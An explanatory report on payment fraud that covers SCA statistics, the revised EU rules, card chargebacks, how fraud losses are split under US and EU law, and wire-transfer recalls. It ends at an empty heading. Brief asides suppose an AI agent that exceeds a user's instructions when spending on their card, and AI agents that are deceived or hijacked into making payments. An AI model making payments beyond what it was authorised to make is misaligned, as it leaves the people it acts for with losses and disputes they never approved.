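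Within the EEA, card payments without strong customer authentication (SCA) had about twice the fraud rate of those with it, by both value and number. When the acquirer was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. Authentication probably does prevent fraud, but these ratios don't measure how much, because providers don't choose at random which payments to authenticate.

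Suppose risky payments would have 40 basis points of fraud without a challenge, ordinary payments would have 4, and a challenge stops three-quarters of fraud. If an issuer challenges all the risky payments and none of the ordinary ones, the challenged payments end up with 10 basis points of fraud and the rest with 4. Someone comparing only these two rates could conclude that challenges increase fraud, although they prevented three-quarters of the fraud on risky payments.

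Credit transfers with SCA have higher fraud rates than those without it. The EBA and ECB explain that providers tend to authenticate larger or riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go to the customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. If issuers also challenge the riskier card payments, the twofold difference for cards understates the effect of SCA.

Other differences between payments with and without SCA could make SCA look more effective than it is. Card payments with SCA include chip-and-PIN purchases in shops, which have little fraud for reasons besides the PIN. Criminals also seek out payments that need no authentication, and if every payment needed it, some would switch to deceiving cardholders. Even with SCA, payments through acquirers outside the EEA had much more fraud than payments within it, so missing authentication can't explain the whole gap between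 the regions.

An issuer could get a better answer by challenging a random share of the payments it would normally exempt and comparing the fraud in the two groups. This would measure the effect only on low-risk payments. Measuring it on risky payments within the EEA would require the issuer to skip challenges at random, which the law does not allow.

### The revised European rules

The EU is replacing its payments law with a Payment Services Regulation and a new directive. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic committee has since recommended approval, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably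 between November 2028 and January 2029.

The April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps SCA and dynamic linking but changes what counts as two factors. A provider could use two physical or behavioural traits, such as a fingerprint and a face, if it showed the national regulator that the two traits were independent and secure. The provider could not require a smartphone for authentication unless the customer had agreed to a service that works only through an app. It would also have to offer people with disabilities, older people and people with low digital skills a free method that suited them.

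The text also requires SCA for remote actions that could lead to fraud later, such as changing a password, raising a spending limit or adding a card to a digital wallet. A customer could still be deceived into confirming the criminal's phone. The new rules also require the payer's provider to check each payment for fraud before carrying it out, and the payee's provider to do so before making the money available. A provider that fails to check would be liable for the payer's loss.

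The risk-analysis exemption would probably remain, but its ceilings might change because the regulation does not fix them. The EBA would have a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new technical standards. These must define low-risk payments, set out how to calculate fraud rates and divide them between issuers and acquirers, and require reports and audits. A provider could insist on authentication even for an exempt payment if it thought the circumstances required it.

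## How a chargeback reverses a card payment

If a thief's payment gets past both the fraud model and any challenge, the cardholder can dispute it with the issuer, which can use a chargeback to take the money back from the merchant's side. Visa says it processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, though some concerned faulty or missing goods rather than fraud.

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a $400 camera from an online shop. The shop ships it the next day. Three weeks later the cardholder, who has never heard of the shop, finds the charge on a statement.

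### From the complaint to a ruling

The cardholder reports the charge to the issuer, which cancels the card and usually credits the account $400 while it investigates. According to the consumer website ChargebackWin, the issuer may take back this provisional credit if the merchant's evidence is convincing; otherwise, the credit becomes permanent.

The issuer files the dispute under a reason code, which identifies the type of complaint and determines the deadlines and the evidence that counts. For the camera, the Visa code would be 10.4, which covers card-not-present fraud. The nearest Mastercard code is 4837, "No Cardholder Authorisation". This code accounted for 41% of the acquirer Elavon's Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to its *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*.

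Once the issuer files the chargeback, the network moves $400 from the acquirer to the issuer, and the acquirer recovers it from the shop. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputes, says the merchant's account is debited at the time of filing. The shop therefore has to contest the chargeback to get its money back.

How far the merchant's side can contest a chargeback depends on the complaint. The acquirer Valitor describes two paths for Visa disputes. Claims of fraud or missing authorisation go through "allocation", in which Visa's system applies the rules to the payment record and assigns the loss automatically. According to ChargebackStop's *Visa Chargebacks in 2026*, a shop that did not use 3-D Secure normally bears the loss. Visa (2016) gives examples of grounds for a response: the cardholder no longer wants to dispute the payment,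 the shop has already refunded it, the dispute is invalid, or the shop has compelling evidence. Processing errors and complaints about goods go through "collaboration", which gives the banks one more round of argument.

The camera shop's courier receipt proves only that someone took delivery at the address the thief supplied. Many shops would give up here, but if this one continued, its acquirer would begin pre-arbitration, a final exchange between the two banks before the network rules on the case. The time limits below come from Elavon's *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes*, and the last column adds them up.

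| Step in a Visa fraud dispute | Time limit | Latest day after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer opens the dispute | 120 days from the sale | 120 |
| Acquirer begins pre-arbitration | 30 days | 150 |
| Issuer responds | 30 days | 180 |
| Acquirer asks Visa to rule | 10 days | 190 |

So the banks could still be arguing six months after the sale. Merchants get less time than the banks because payment processors need part of each 30-day period. The processor Adyen gives merchants 9 days to answer a Visa dispute over a payment processed locally in the United States or Canada, and 18 days elsewhere, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute software. Since April 2025, Visa has also charged higher dispute fees for longer delays in those two countries (O'Neill, *Visa Rule Changes*, 2025).

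Mastercard first tries to settle the dispute informally by giving the merchant 72 hours to offer a refund or evidence, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026). If the merchant doesn't respond, the claim becomes a formal chargeback. The merchant's side then has 45 days to demand the money again through a "second presentment", according to DeCorte's *Mastercard Chargeback Process* (2025).

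Arbitration rarely makes sense for a $400 camera. The losing side pays a fee of $600 at Visa or $575 at Mastercard, according to Chargeflow's *Chargeback Arbitration Process* (2026). If the shop has a probability *q* of winning at Visa, it stands to regain $400 with probability *q* and to lose another $600 otherwise. Going ahead pays only when

400*q* > 600(1 − *q*), or equivalently *q* > 60%.

For arbitration over an $80 purchase to be worthwhile, the shop would have to be 88% sure of winning, even before counting its staff's time. Stripe does not take its merchants' cases to arbitration.

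### What each party ends up with

Say the shop paid $280 for the camera and its acquirer charges $20 for each chargeback. The table shows how much better or worse off each party is than before the purchase. It values the camera at $280 throughout and ignores the ordinary fees on the sale.

| Party | After the shop ships the camera and receives its money | After the provisional credit | After the chargeback |
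|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | −$400 | $0 | $0 |
| Issuer | $0 | −$400 | $0 |
| Acquirer | $0 | $0 | +$20 |
| Shop | +$120 | +$120 | −$300 |
| Thief | +$280 | +$280 | +$280 |

Every column adds up to zero. The chargeback repays the cardholder by moving the loss to the shop, which no longer has the camera or the $400 and must also pay the fee. The thief still has the camera, and the shop would have to find the thief to get it back.

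The shop's loss is probably larger. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses* (2025) puts the average cost to a merchant at $128 in outside fees and internal costs, compared with $9 to $10 for a US bank. With $128 in place of the $20 fee, the shop would lose $408, more than the camera's price. Mastercard sells services for avoiding disputes, so it has an interest in a high figure. But even a much lower handling cost would be large compared with the average fraudulent card payment in the EEA, which is €76.

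### Why the merchant's side pays

The issuer can claim the $400 without suing the camera shop, with which it has no contract. Visa's rules govern the banks in its system, and Visa refers merchants to the agreements they have signed with their acquirers. The issuer therefore claims the money from the acquirer under Visa's rules, and the acquirer claims it from the shop under the merchant agreement. Visa can include the chargeback in the acquirer's next settlement, and the acquirer can deduct it from the shop's next payout.

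The acquirer owes the money even if the merchant can't pay, so it is a guarantor for every merchant it signs up. This is a considerable risk when customers pay long before they receive anything. If a merchant fails before delivering, the cardholder's bank can dispute the payment up to 120 days after the last date the cardholder expected the goods or services, but no later than 540 days after the network processed the payment, according to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*. Someone who books a cruise a year ahead can therefore still dispute the payment after the cruise line collapses.

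Visa saw a large increase in such disputes when merchants went bankrupt during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under its rules, a supermarket that sold another company's gift cards could also face disputes many months later if that company failed, even though the supermarket had delivered the cards. Visa therefore shortened the time limit for disputes over these cards in October 2021.

Acquirers hold back part of a merchant's sales as a reserve to cover later chargebacks. Suppose a shop sells $50,000 of goods a month and its acquirer holds 10% of sales for six months. The reserve levels off at $30,000. If the owner then disappears without shipping the last two months' orders, customers can dispute up to $100,000, and the acquirer could lose $70,000. A larger reserve would reduce that loss but leave honest shops with less cash to buy stock.

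The networks also monitor how many disputes merchants and acquirers generate. Visa counts the payments that issuers report as fraud, adds the number of disputes, and divides the total by the number of settled payments, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025). A fraudulent payment that an issuer both reports and charges back can therefore count twice.

On 1 April 2026, Visa lowered the ratio at which it classes a merchant as excessive from 220 basis points to 150 in most regions, as Visa (2025) had announced. The merchant must also have at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. Acquirers have lower limits, which apply to all their merchants combined. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists a charge of $4 per count for an acquirer between 50 and 70 basis points and $8 for one at 70 or above. The charge for an excessive merchant is also $8.

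A shop that handles 200,000 payments in a month might have 1,000 that issuers report and charge back as fraud, and another 1,200 that customers dispute for other reasons. Each fraud counts twice, once as a report and once as a chargeback, so the total is 3,200, or 160 basis points. The shop would have been within the limit in March 2026 and over it in April, when the charge would have been $25,600.

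An ordinary shop should stay well below these limits. The EEA figure of one fraudulent remote card payment in 1,470 is about 7 basis points by number, or 14 if every fraud counted twice. Mastercard has similar programmes, and The Paypers warns that merchants who keep exceeding the networks' limits risk steep fines and eventually losing the ability to take cards, which could hurt an online shop more than the $8 charges.

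### Genuine buyers who claim fraud

An issuer can't always tell a victim from a customer who regrets a purchase. The card industry calls false claims by genuine buyers "friendly fraud" or "first-party misuse". Some of these buyers are lying, while others don't recognise the company name on their statement or don't know that a relative used the card.

Visa's main defence is a set of rules called Compelling Evidence 3.0 that let a merchant link a disputed purchase to earlier ones by the same cardholder, for example through the same device. Visa says the rules are designed to identify cardholders who took part in online purchases they now claim were fraudulent. The camera shop could not use them against the victim, who had never bought anything there. The rules are less reliable when a thief breaks into a customer's existing account at a shop, because the customer did make the account's earlier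 purchases.

Public estimates of the share of disputes that are false are poor. SeamlessChex's *2026 Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program Guide* attributes an estimate of roughly 75% to Visa, but the guide's monitoring thresholds contradict Visa's own, so the figure deserves little weight. Merchants and sellers of dispute software also have reasons to prefer a high number.

A better estimate would be hard to produce, because the reason code records only what the cardholder claimed and the outcome doesn't show whether the claim was true. A merchant might win because the customer lied or because an honest customer's claim missed a deadline, and might lose because contesting the claim would have cost more than the goods. A bank could thoroughly investigate a random sample of disputes, but it would still sometimes have to guess whether the cardholder was telling the truth. Even if only 5% of Visa's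 disputes in 2025 were false, that would be 5.3 million.

### Cardholders who are refused a refund

Issuers that try to reject false claims also turn away real victims. WSB-TV's *He thought he got a deal on a Barbie Dream House* describes how Nick Saunders entered his card details on a fake site that looked like the retailer Wayfair's. About two weeks later, he found nine charges of $1,871 each. Wells Fargo at first denied the family's claims but cleared the charges after the station contacted it.

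TMJ4, a Wisconsin station, reported that someone used Lori Moore's PayPal debit card after she lost it. PayPal refused three times to refund $451, saying there wasn't enough evidence. It still didn't pay after police cited a man for using the card, but did so the morning after a reporter asked about the case. WMAR-2 News' *Maryland woman disputes $400 in gift card charges, warns holiday shoppers* reports that Truist bank told Karen Anderson she had bought $400 of gift cards herself, then refunded her after the station enquired.

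Consumer reporters look for stories like these, so they don't show how often banks wrongly refuse a claim. They do show that a claim can fail before any merchant has answered it. The cardholder can't file a chargeback with the network directly and depends on the issuer to do so. (What the law requires the issuer to refund is a separate question from what it can recover through a chargeback.)

Cardholders have more difficulty getting a refund when the bank's records suggest they approved the payment. Beverly Gellert, a 73-year-old Canadian, reported $9,740 of college tuition charges three days after they appeared, according to HeadTopics' *TD Denies Fraud Reimbursement for Alberta Senior After $9,740 Credit Card Charge*. Her bank, TD, refused to refund her and later said that someone had approved the charges in its app and that a device she often used had been logged in around the time of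 the charges. She insists she never approved them. Canada's banking ombudsman told reporters that its banking cases rose from about 2,500 in 2024 to more than 8,200 in 2026, and that about a third involved fraud.

Some victims do approve the payment, without understanding what it is for. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Banking app prompt contained clear warnings that transaction was a scam* describes the case of Manuel, a man in New Zealand who thought he was entering his card details to receive money for something he was selling. A fraudster used them for a $4,112 hotel booking in Dubai, and Manuel approved it in his banking app without reading the message. British banks refuse refunds to people tricked into approving card payments, according to Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service told Which? in June 2026 that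 complaints about authorised fraud involving a mix of payment types were still rising.

Even when the bank files a chargeback, the merchant can contest it and win. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank warned customer payments were high risk* (2026) concerns Susan, who paid $55,000 by card to a Singapore-based merchant through an online trading platform and then could not withdraw her money. The payment records described the transactions as gold purchases. The chargebacks failed after the merchant contested them.

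### The conditions for a working reversal

Card payments can be reversed because they meet five conditions:

1. There is an identified counterparty. The network knows which acquirer handled the payment, so the issuer can recover the money without finding the thief.
2. The loss is a quantity that someone can restore. The cardholder doesn't need the same dollars back, and any other $400 will do. The shop can't replace its camera without paying for another one.
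3. There is a record. Both banks can see the amount, the date and the merchant, so they can argue about who made the payment without first having to establish that it happened.
4. There is a time limit. Once it has passed, the shop can safely spend the money and the acquirer can release the reserve. A shorter limit would free the money sooner but leave out victims who are slow to check their statements.
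5. There is a solvent guarantor. If the shop has closed or its owner has vanished, the acquirer still has to pay.

These conditions make it possible to return the money, but someone must first accept that the payment was wrong. Gellert disputed an exact amount paid to a known college, well within 120 days. TD had detailed records of the transaction, but it refused her because those records pointed to her own device. A purchase by a deceived AI agent could leave similar evidence.

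## Which party pays for card fraud

A cardholder's right to a refund comes from the law and from the card networks' policies, and it doesn't depend on whether the issuer wins a chargeback. If the issuer has to refund a customer but can't recover the money from the merchant's side, the issuer bears the loss. Customers don't always get a refund, though, and in several European countries they bear most of the losses from card fraud.

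### What American cardholders can lose

Regulation Z covers credit cards in the United States. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official commentary, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 or the value the thief obtained before the cardholder told the issuer, whichever is less. The cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders goods online or by phone with only the details printed on the card, so the victim of the $400 camera fraud in the last section wouldn't have to pay.

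An issuer that wants to charge the cardholder must first conduct a reasonable investigation, and it can't reject a claim just because the cardholder didn't file a police report. The statute behind the rule, available on GovInfo, puts the burden on the issuer to show that the conditions for charging the cardholder are met.

This protection has exceptions. A company that gets ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to accept more liability, although its employees keep the $50 limit. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative is liable for whatever the relative spends, even beyond what the cardholder allowed, until the cardholder tells the issuer to stop accepting the relative's purchases. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say similar reasoning arguably applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

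Regulation E covers debit cards, and the limit on the customer's liability depends on how quickly they report the problem. The table summarises *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| When the customer reports a lost or stolen debit card | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
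| After two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the theft | The amounts above, plus everything taken after the 60 days |

The bank can charge the customer for the later thefts only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented them. In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a customer knows on Monday that a thief has taken her card but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer can owe $50 of Tuesday's theft, because it fell within the two days, and $450 of Thursday's, which brings her to the $500 limit. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she would owe at most $150.

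Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Someone who writes the PIN on the card has the same protection as someone who memorises it.

### Zero-liability policies

The card networks promise customers more than US law requires. Visa's *Zero Liability Policy* requires issuers to replace money stolen through credit or debit cards within five business days of the customer's report. The policy does not cover certain commercial cards, anonymous prepaid cards or payments that Visa did not process. Issuers can also withhold or take back the provisional refund because of gross negligence, late reporting or the results of their investigation.

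Mastercard's promise applies only if the customer took reasonable care of the card and promptly reported its loss. It excludes certain commercial cards and unregistered prepaid cards, such as gift cards.

In the United States, the legal limits on a customer's liability still apply when a card network's policy does not. A customer who wrote her PIN on her card might lose the policy's protection, but she owes no more than $50 if she reports the theft the next day. In other countries, the policy's conditions can matter more because the law may also let the bank charge a careless customer.

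### The European limit and its exception

The EU's current payments law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2, text on EUR-Lex), requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The bank can hold back the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. The customer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

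Member states can let the bank charge the customer up to €50 when someone misuses a lost, stolen or misappropriated card. The customer owes nothing if they couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment. They also owe nothing if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication (SCA), unless they acted fraudulently.

However, a customer who fails through gross negligence to keep a card or passcode safe bears the entire loss on a payment made with SCA. The directive's preamble gives the example of keeping a passcode beside the card where a thief can easily read it. Under the American commentary, banks must disregard almost the same behaviour. If a thief uses such a card and PIN to withdraw 1,000 dollars or euros and the customer reports it the next day, an American customer owes at most $50, while a European customer could owe the full €1,000.

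Banks were often refusing to refund phishing victims on the ground of gross negligence, so Belgium's economy ministry asked whether grossly negligent customers are liable even when they couldn't have detected the theft. The European Commission answered on the EBA website that they are, with no cap on their liability.

PSD2 requires the bank to prove gross negligence, and its record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. In Canada, TD relied on such records when it refused to refund Beverly Gellert. The planned Payment Services Regulation would keep the next-day refund, but The Paypers reports that banks could also withhold the refund when they have objectively justified grounds to suspect gross negligence. Customers could then wait longer for their money when they and the bank disagree about whether the customer was careless.

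### Moving losses between companies

Once the customer has a refund, the issuer and the merchant's side have to divide the loss. Card networks sometimes encourage companies to adopt a security measure through a liability shift, which moves fraud losses to a party that hasn't adopted it.

The best-known US example concerns EMV, the chip standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Issuers used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. From October 2015, the loss fell on the shop's side if a criminal copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a shop without a chip reader. The issuer still bore the loss if the original card had no chip.

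For example, criminals might spend $500 a year with counterfeit cards at a shop where a chip reader would cost $300 a year. Before the liability shift, issuers bore the $500 loss, so the shop had no direct financial reason to buy the reader. After the shift, the shop bore the loss if it had no reader, so buying one saved it $200 a year.

The results were disappointing at first. The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, tracked debit card fraud on two kinds of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send separate messages for authorisation and clearing, while single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, combine them. Between 2015 and 2021, counterfeit fraud as a share of in-person spending fell on single-message networks but not on dual-message ones. Over the next two years, the rate fell by 0.9 basis points to 8.0 on dual-message networks and rose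 by 0.5 basis points to 2.2 on single-message ones.

Progress may have been slow partly because American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, so criminals could still copy a stripe and use the copy at any terminal that accepted stripes. Fuel pumps also had until April 2021 to switch, which fits the later fall on dual-message networks. The figures don't separate shops with chip readers from those without, so they can't show how much fraud the chips or the shift prevented.

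Fraud also moved online. Card-not-present purchases made up 54.3% of debit fraud losses in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which attributes part of the move to the added security of chips. Online fraud would have grown even if criminals had not changed their methods, because card-not-present purchases rose from 9.6% of debit payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023.

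The liability shift for 3-D Secure works in the opposite direction. If the issuer has authenticated the buyer, the loss normally moves from the merchant's side to the issuer. In the camera example, the shop would keep its $400, the cardholder would still get a refund, and the issuer would lose $400. This gives the issuer a reason to assess the buyer carefully.

European law has a similar rule. A merchant or its payment provider that fails to accept SCA must compensate the payer's bank for the loss.

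### Who bears the losses

Customers in the EEA, including businesses and individuals, bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. That was about €505 million, or roughly 1.3 basis points of card spending. Customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers.

Customers' share of card losses ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. Customers bore the overwhelming majority in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania, while issuers in Ireland covered more than 80%. The EBA and ECB warn that the split can be unusual in countries with very few fraud cases, and that banks may report losses differently.

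Customers could bear such large shares even with the €50 limit, because the average fraudulent card payment in the EEA is only €76. If every fraud were a single payment of that size and every customer owed €50, customers would bear about two-thirds of the losses. But most card fraud is remote, and customers often can't know their card number has been copied until the payment appears. The law doesn't allow the €50 charge in those cases. The EBA and ECB suggest that national authorities and banks may be interpreting "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers with more of the losses.

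The division of fraud losses on American debit cards has changed sharply over time. The Federal Reserve's figures cover issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. The last two columns of the table below multiply each party's share of losses by the overall fraud rate, which rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023.

| Party | Share of losses, 2011 | Share of losses, 2023 | Basis points of spending, 2011 | Basis points of spending, 2023 |
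|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | Under 0.14 | 3.8 |

The issuers' share fell by more than half, but their losses per dollar of spending rose slightly. Merchants and cardholders absorbed nearly all the growth in fraud. Merchants bore 65.1% of card-not-present losses, and the growth of online shopping explains much of the rise in their share.

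Cardholders bore 56.3% of the losses on prepaid cards, a higher share than on any other type of card. The fraud rate on prepaid cards was 312.6 basis points, almost 18 times the overall rate. But prepaid cards can't explain the whole increase, because the Kansas City Fed excluded them and still found that cardholders' loss rates rose on both kinds of network, for purchases in shops and online.

It is unclear why American cardholders now bear so much of the loss. The $50 limit on their liability still lets banks charge them for a large part of a typical fraud, since the average fraudulent payment on dual-message networks was a little over $64. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* gives the example of a $35 theft, which the bank may charge entirely to the customer. Zero-liability policies should remove most of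 these charges, so some of the losses probably come from cards the policies exclude, claims that issuers rejected and thefts that customers reported late. The Federal Reserve's figures don't separate these causes.

### How merchants and shoppers fund the losses

Issuers recover some of their fraud losses through interchange, a fee that the merchant's acquirer pays the issuer on each purchase and passes on to the merchant. Federal Reserve rules cap this fee for debit cards from large US issuers at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. An issuer that meets fraud-prevention standards can charge one cent more. On an $80 purchase, the maximum is 21 + 4 + 1 = 26 cents.

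The 4 cents come from the 5-basis-point part, which is meant to cover issuers' fraud losses. *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, by the lobby group Merchants Payments Coalition, argues that merchants prepay the banks' losses this way and then also bear half of all fraud losses. Chain Drug Review, a trade publication, adds that the 5 basis points haven't changed since 2011, even though issuers' share of losses has fallen by more than half.

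The figures support the first complaint better than the second. The issuers' share of fraud losses fell, but the fraud rate more than doubled, and issuers lost about 5.0 basis points in 2023, almost exactly what the fee allows for. On average, the fee therefore covered the large issuers' fraud losses, although individual issuers could lose much more or less. Merchants lost 8.8 basis points directly and paid up to 5 more through the fee, for a total of up to 13.8. Cardholders lost another 3.8.

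Merchants presumably recover much of this through higher prices. If the shop passed on all 13.8 basis points, an $80 pair of boots would cost about 11 cents more. Customers who pay cash would also pay the extra 11 cents, even though their purchases carry no risk of card fraud.

The cap is in dispute. In August 2025, a federal court in North Dakota ruled that the Federal Reserve had included costs in the cap that the law doesn't allow, but it suspended its ruling during an appeal. The Federal Reserve's December 2025 report still lists the cap as the current rule. Chain Drug Review reports that merchant groups wrote to the Federal Reserve the day before the report came out, urging it to finalise a lower cap. They cited the Federal Reserve's November 2023 statement that issuers' allowable costs had fallen significantly.

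### Charging whoever can prevent the fraud

One way to judge these arrangements is to ask who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Legal economists call this party the least-cost avoider and argue that it should bear the loss.

Suppose criminals who copy cards at cash machines steal an average of $6 a year per customer. The bank could prevent this by spending $1 per customer on better cards. Customers could prevent it only by inspecting every machine before using it, which would take $20 worth of their time each year. If customers bear the losses, the thefts continue, because customers won't spend $20 to save $6 and the bank has little reason to spend $1 to save someone else's money. Customers can rarely tell which bank is safer, so they can't easily switch to one that protects them better. If the bank bears the losses, it spends the $1, and the bank and its customers are better off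 by a total of $5 per customer.

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, compared how the United States and Britain handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to the bank's systems. Anderson argued that British banks grew careless and later suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud.

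British customers who disputed withdrawals could be prosecuted as well as refused a refund. A court convicted John Munden, a policeman, of attempted fraud after he complained about withdrawals he said he hadn't made. He won his appeal in 1996 after his bank refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

Anderson's comparison is good evidence that banks respond to liability, but Britain and America differed in other ways, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the burden of proof. Recent figures also don't support a simple link between customer protection and low fraud. American law protects careless customers more than European law does, yet in-person debit fraud in the United States was 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks and 5.1 on single-message ones in 2023. The Kansas City Fed gives a figure of 0.7 basis points for cards in the EEA.

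Part of the explanation may be that no company could introduce chip cards alone. Issuers had to replace the cards and merchants had to replace the terminals, and neither investment was worth much without the other. A company that bears fraud losses will also tolerate them if prevention costs more. The 2015 liability shift addressed the first problem by making the side that hadn't upgraded pay for fraud.

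For online fraud, it is harder to tell which party can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. The shop knows the delivery address and can delay sending the goods, while the issuer knows the card's history and can contact the cardholder. The 3-D Secure liability shift makes sense on this view because the issuer decides whether to approve the buyer after receiving the shop's information.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

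Customers can also prevent some fraud by keeping a PIN secret or reading a message before tapping "approve". If the bank always refunds them, they have less reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard.

Under Regulation E, customers pay for reporting slowly, not for being careless. Reporting a stolen card takes a few minutes and can stop further thefts, so customers can prevent those losses more easily than the bank can. The rule is also easier to apply than one based on carelessness, because a phone call leaves a dated record, while the bank and the customer may disagree about how careful the customer was.

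The European exception for gross negligence gives customers more reason to take care, but it also gives banks a reason to blame them. The Belgian question suggests that banks were already using the exception against phishing victims, some of whom may have made an ordinary mistake under pressure. A bank that can make customers pay for such mistakes has less reason to redesign a confusing approval message.

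Requiring banks to refund fraud losses could reduce fraud overall even if it made customers more careless. Suppose the requirement led banks to take precautions that cut annual losses from $100 million to $40 million. Customers' added carelessness would have to increase the remaining losses by 150% to cancel out that reduction. An increase that large seems unlikely for copied card numbers, which customers can do little to protect, but more plausible for fraud that needs the customer's help. Even customers who expect a full refund have some reason to avoid fraud, since they may spend hours on the phone and wait days for the money and a new card.

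Comparing European countries can't show how much refunds affect how careful customers are. Where customers bear most of the losses, they may have become more careful, but their banks may also have become less careful, and both would affect the fraud rate. A better test would change the refund rule for only some of a bank's customers, then compare how often each group fell victim to fraud.

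## Recalling a fraudulent wire transfer

Businesses and house buyers use wire transfers to send large sums from one bank account to another. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient keeps it until the recipient's bank agrees to return it or a court intervenes. A chargeback, by contrast, takes the money from the merchant's side before the banks settle the dispute.

Suppose a company owes a supplier $200,000. A criminal who has broken into the supplier's email sends the company new bank details, and on Friday afternoon the company wires the money to the criminal's account. (The FBI calls this business email compromise.) On Monday the supplier asks why it hasn't received its money.

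### Why a wire is final

American wires generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have adopted. It treats a wire as a chain of payment orders. The company sends an order to its bank, and that bank sends another to the recipient's bank, sometimes through banks in between. Under section 4A-211, a sender's power to cancel depends on which banks have accepted the orders sent to them. New Mexico Statutes' *Cancellation and amendment of payment order* (2018) reproduces the section with the official comments.

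The company can cancel the order without consent until its own bank accepts it, as long as the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on the request. But the bank accepts the order by sending out its own, normally soon after receiving the company's. After that, the company needs its bank's agreement, and the cancellation takes effect only if the bank also cancels the order it sent.

The recipient's bank usually has no choice about accepting a wire. According to the comments in the D.C. Code (1992), the bank accepts a wire sent over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, when the Federal Reserve credits the bank's account with final payment. The bank then owes the $200,000 to its customer. The sender's debt is also paid at that moment, so an honest supplier can ship goods without worrying that the buyer will take the money back.

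After that, unless everyone affected agrees, cancellation requires one of four grounds:

1. The account holder did not authorise the payment.
2. The sender mistakenly issued the same order twice.
3. The sender mistakenly paid someone who was not entitled to the money.
4. The sender mistakenly paid more than the recipient was entitled to.

The deceived company would presumably rely on the third ground, because it owed the criminal nothing. If the criminal had broken into the company's bank account and sent the wire, the first would apply. (Whether a wire sent by a hijacked AI agent counts as unauthorised is a separate question.)

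Even with a valid ground for the recall, the recipient's bank can refuse unless a transfer system's rules or an agreement between the banks requires it to cooperate. According to the official comments, the bank may refuse because it cannot tell whether the sender's claim is true or whether it could recover the money from its customer, or because it does not want to antagonise that customer by withholding the funds.

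If the criminal has already withdrawn the money, a bank that agrees to cancel the transfer can try to recover it from the criminal under the law of mistake and restitution, but this is little help if the criminal has disappeared. Unlike a card acquirer, the recipient's bank doesn't have to cover what its customer can't or won't repay.

### From the victim's report to the money's return

The company first calls its bank, which identifies the wire to the recipient's bank and asks that bank to cancel it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to also ask for a letter of indemnity or a hold-harmless letter, in which the sending side promises to cover any losses the recipient's bank incurs by cooperating.

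A bank would want this because it might have to pay its customer from its own funds if it returns the $200,000 and the customer then proves that the company owed the money. Section 4A-211 already makes the sender liable for such losses, including legal fees, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A letter puts the promise in writing before the bank acts.

The recipient's bank can check whether the money is still in the account and, if so, freeze it. A freeze stops the criminal from withdrawing the money, but it doesn't settle who owns it. The bank may return the money if its customer consents or if it accepts that the victim has a valid ground for recovering it. Otherwise, the victim may need a court order.

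The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a March 2025 case in which an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired more than $1.3 million after receiving an email that seemed to come from a title company. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the receiving account and learned that other victims had sent money there too. The account's owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the FBI sought a freeze there as well.

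A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because the first victim's report had led to a freeze, the recipient's bank asked the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

### Stopping a payment on its way

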